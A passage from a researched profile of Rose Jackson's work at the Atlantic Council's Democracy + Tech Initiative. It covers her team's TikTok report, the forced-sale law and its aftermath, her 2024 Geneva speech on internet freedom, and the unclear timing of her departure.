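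Most apps collect data similar to TikTok's, but the danger was greater for people whom Chinese security services wanted to find, such as dissidents. ByteDance employees had used TikTok data to track American journalists and try to identify their sources. A former ByteDance executive alleged that Communist Party officials had used the company's data in 2018 to locate protesters in Hong Kong.

China could also use the app for propaganda. TikTok had suppressed videos on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and 26% of Americans under 30 regularly got news on the app. But Facebook and X had hosted many more Chinese influence campaigns. Such campaigns work best across several platforms at once, so banning TikTok would remove only one of their outlets.

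Nobody outside the companies could measure these dangers properly, because US law required platforms to disclose almost nothing about their algorithms or their removal of posts. TikTok had proposed a partial remedy, Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary would keep US data on servers run by Oracle, and outsiders would inspect the code. The researchers doubted that inspectors would find one hidden entry point among millions of lines. They also worried that the plan could give the US government influence over what people were allowed to post.

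A full ban had other problems. Millions of Americans used TikTok for business. Users might get around a ban with virtual private networks, which disguise their location, and the government would then have to decide whether to police those too. Russia and China could cite an American ban to justify their own. CFIUS, the government's main committee for reviewing foreign investments, works largely in secret, so the public might never learn the reasons for a decision. It was also unclear why CFIUS treated TikTok as a threat but let the Chinese company Tencent keep large stakes in American game companies, which also collect data and let players talk to each other.

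For the short term, Jackson, Stodder and Thibaut wanted officials to deal separately with specific espionage risks. The government had already banned TikTok from most federal devices, and they thought that extending the ban to companies in sensitive industries could be useful. In the longer term, they proposed:

- a federal privacy law for all companies;
- common rules on what platforms must disclose, including about their algorithms;
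- a definition of "critical information infrastructure", the communication systems the country cannot do without;
- a strategy that joined domestic technology policy to foreign policy.

The report makes a persuasive case that a ban would not solve the wider problem of China's access to Americans' data, but a weaker case against a forced sale. A privacy law would reduce the data available to China from every source, but it would not change who could give orders to ByteDance. Disclosure rules might help outsiders notice manipulation, though the researchers doubted that inspectors could find everything. Their remedies therefore do the least to address the one risk they considered unique to TikTok. They acknowledged that a sale was possible in principle, but expected China to block it and thought it would barely limit China's wider activities.

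### A law, several delays and a partial sale

Two months later, Congress voted to force a sale of TikTok. The House passed the measure by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, according to a collection of comments by the Atlantic Council (2025). ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market.

Kitsch Liao, one of the contributors, thought ByteDance was using free speech arguments to distract from the real question of why TikTok could not become an American company without ties to the Chinese state. Liao also cited research from 2019 to 2021 that found the app could download and run new code remotely, although Citizen Lab had found no evidence of this in the version it examined. Caroline Costello argued that American platforms also monitor their users but do not answer to a hostile foreign government. Costello accepted DFRLab's warning about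 data brokers but still considered TikTok a particular danger to activists and journalists.

Thibaut and Mark Scott, a fellow at the Initiative, repeated that the data problem was much wider than TikTok. Duffy, who had moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, also opposed the ban and, in *Why the TikTok Ban Harms U.S. Interests at Home and Abroad*, urged officials to declassify information about the threat quickly or risk a public backlash and damage to the country's reputation on free speech.

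The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Jackson, Stodder and Thibaut had predicted that a ban based on a theoretical danger would probably fail under the First Amendment. The justices accepted Congress's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data. They answered the objection that TikTok was only one of many data leaks by holding that the government did not have to address every part of a problem at once. The ruling allowed Congress to single out the app but did not address whether doing so was good policy.

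TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the delay while his administration negotiated. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data protection, algorithm security and content moderation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, which Oracle stores. The arrangement goes further than Project Texas because it changes the ownership, but ByteDance still has a role in the business.

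The wider reforms have made much less progress. Biden restricted large transfers of personal data to "countries of concern" in February 2024, and the narrower law on data brokers followed that spring. Samantha Wong, another contributor to the 2025 collection, warned that China could still buy American data through companies in third countries. In November 2026, Marwick (2026) was still asking Congress for two of Jackson's 2021 requests, a comprehensive privacy law and access to platform data for researchers, in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*.

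### The open internet at the United Nations

Jackson's worry that an American ban would help authoritarian governments was connected to her work on internet governance. Engineers, companies, civic groups and governments run the internet together under the multistakeholder model. Some states want governments to have more control. In 2024 UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a statement of common principles for technology, and the Initiative feared that some proposals would duplicate and weaken existing forums.

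On 27 May 2024 Jackson spoke in Geneva at a forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on the internet and development. Other speakers in her session included ministers and regulators from Gabon, Colombia, Lithuania and Burkina Faso, and Iran's deputy minister for communications technology. The organisers asked what the world was missing in its efforts to connect people still offline.

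In *Remarks at the International Telecommunication Union's World Summit on the Information Society*, Jackson (2024) argued that a connection is worth little if people cannot use it freely. About 5.5 billion people were online and a third of the world was not. Women outnumbered men among those offline by 17%, up from 11% in 2019. Only 17% of those online lived in countries where the monitoring group Freedom House considered the internet free. The Initiative estimated that 40% of the world's population lived under governments that restricted information and expression as a matter of policy.

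She named Iran, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Myanmar as among the worst offenders while Iran's deputy minister was taking part in the session. Her written submission contained a similar list without Russia. She also criticised democracies that occasionally use the same methods, often around elections and in the name of security. She said that nobody should be killed for using the internet and that "this too is connectivity".

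Jackson wanted communities to set the rules for their own access, and governments and companies to find new ways to pay for connections in remote places. She also called for privacy protection, open technical standards and an internet on which no government could dictate to everyone else. She did not say how much the connections would cost or who should pay most of the cost. She said that dominance by any one country's technology leads to exploitation, and she included the United States in that criticism. This gave governments outside the West a reason to listen, although some would conclude they needed more state control, which she opposed.

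UN members adopted the compact in September 2024. Komaitis continued the Initiative's work on the subject. In *The multistakeholder model is the engine that powers the internet*, Komaitis (2025) addressed UN negotiators as they prepared a 20-year review of the summit. When the General Assembly completed that review in December 2025, it gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's main open meeting on the subject. The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that supports the open internet, praised the assembly for recognising the internet's borderless and collaborative nature.

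### Departure

The Geneva remarks, which DFRLab published on 3 June 2024, are the newest item on its list of Jackson's publications. A speaker biography from 2024 gives her title as "Senior Director" of the Initiative, while the other biographies call her director. The Initiative was still growing in September 2024, when it hired Scott, according to DFRLab's *Atlantic Council names Mark Scott as senior resident fellow* (2024).

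On 24 December 2024 a job site carried the Atlantic Council's advertisement for a new director, *Director, Democracy + Tech Initiative, Digital Forensic Research Lab* (2024). The council wanted someone to lead the "next phase" after four years of building the first. The Initiative was three and a half years old, so the four years probably include Jackson's earlier policy work at DFRLab. The new director would start immediately, manage at least six staff around the world, raise money and control the budget, for a salary of $160,000 to $210,000. The job appeared again on 9 February 2025, in the Atlantic Council's *Director, Democracy + Tech Initiative, Digital Forensic Research Lab* (2025).

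Jackson also did not contribute to the council's collection of comments on TikTok in January 2025, although she knew the subject well and Thibaut, Scott and Komaitis all took part. She had most likely left by then or was about to. The exact date of her departure and her reasons are unknown.

The Atlantic Council's biography of Jackson described her directorship in the past tense by May 2026, but its *Democracy + Tech Initiative* page still listed her as director in July, and her DFRLab biography still described the job as current in August. Undated biographies on Tech Policy Press and Lawfare also describe it as current. The job advertisements and the gap in her publications are better evidence than these pages, which nobody seems to have updated.

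It is also unclear whether anyone replaced her. In May 2026, DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative* page listed only Graham Brookie, the head of DFRLab, under leadership. Brookie also oversees the Atlantic Council's technology programmes as a vice president. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the senior director of those programmes, is also responsible for the Initiative, according to her Atlantic Council page. Neither has the title that Jackson held.

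A search on 6 December 2026 found no announcement of Jackson's departure and no record of a new job.
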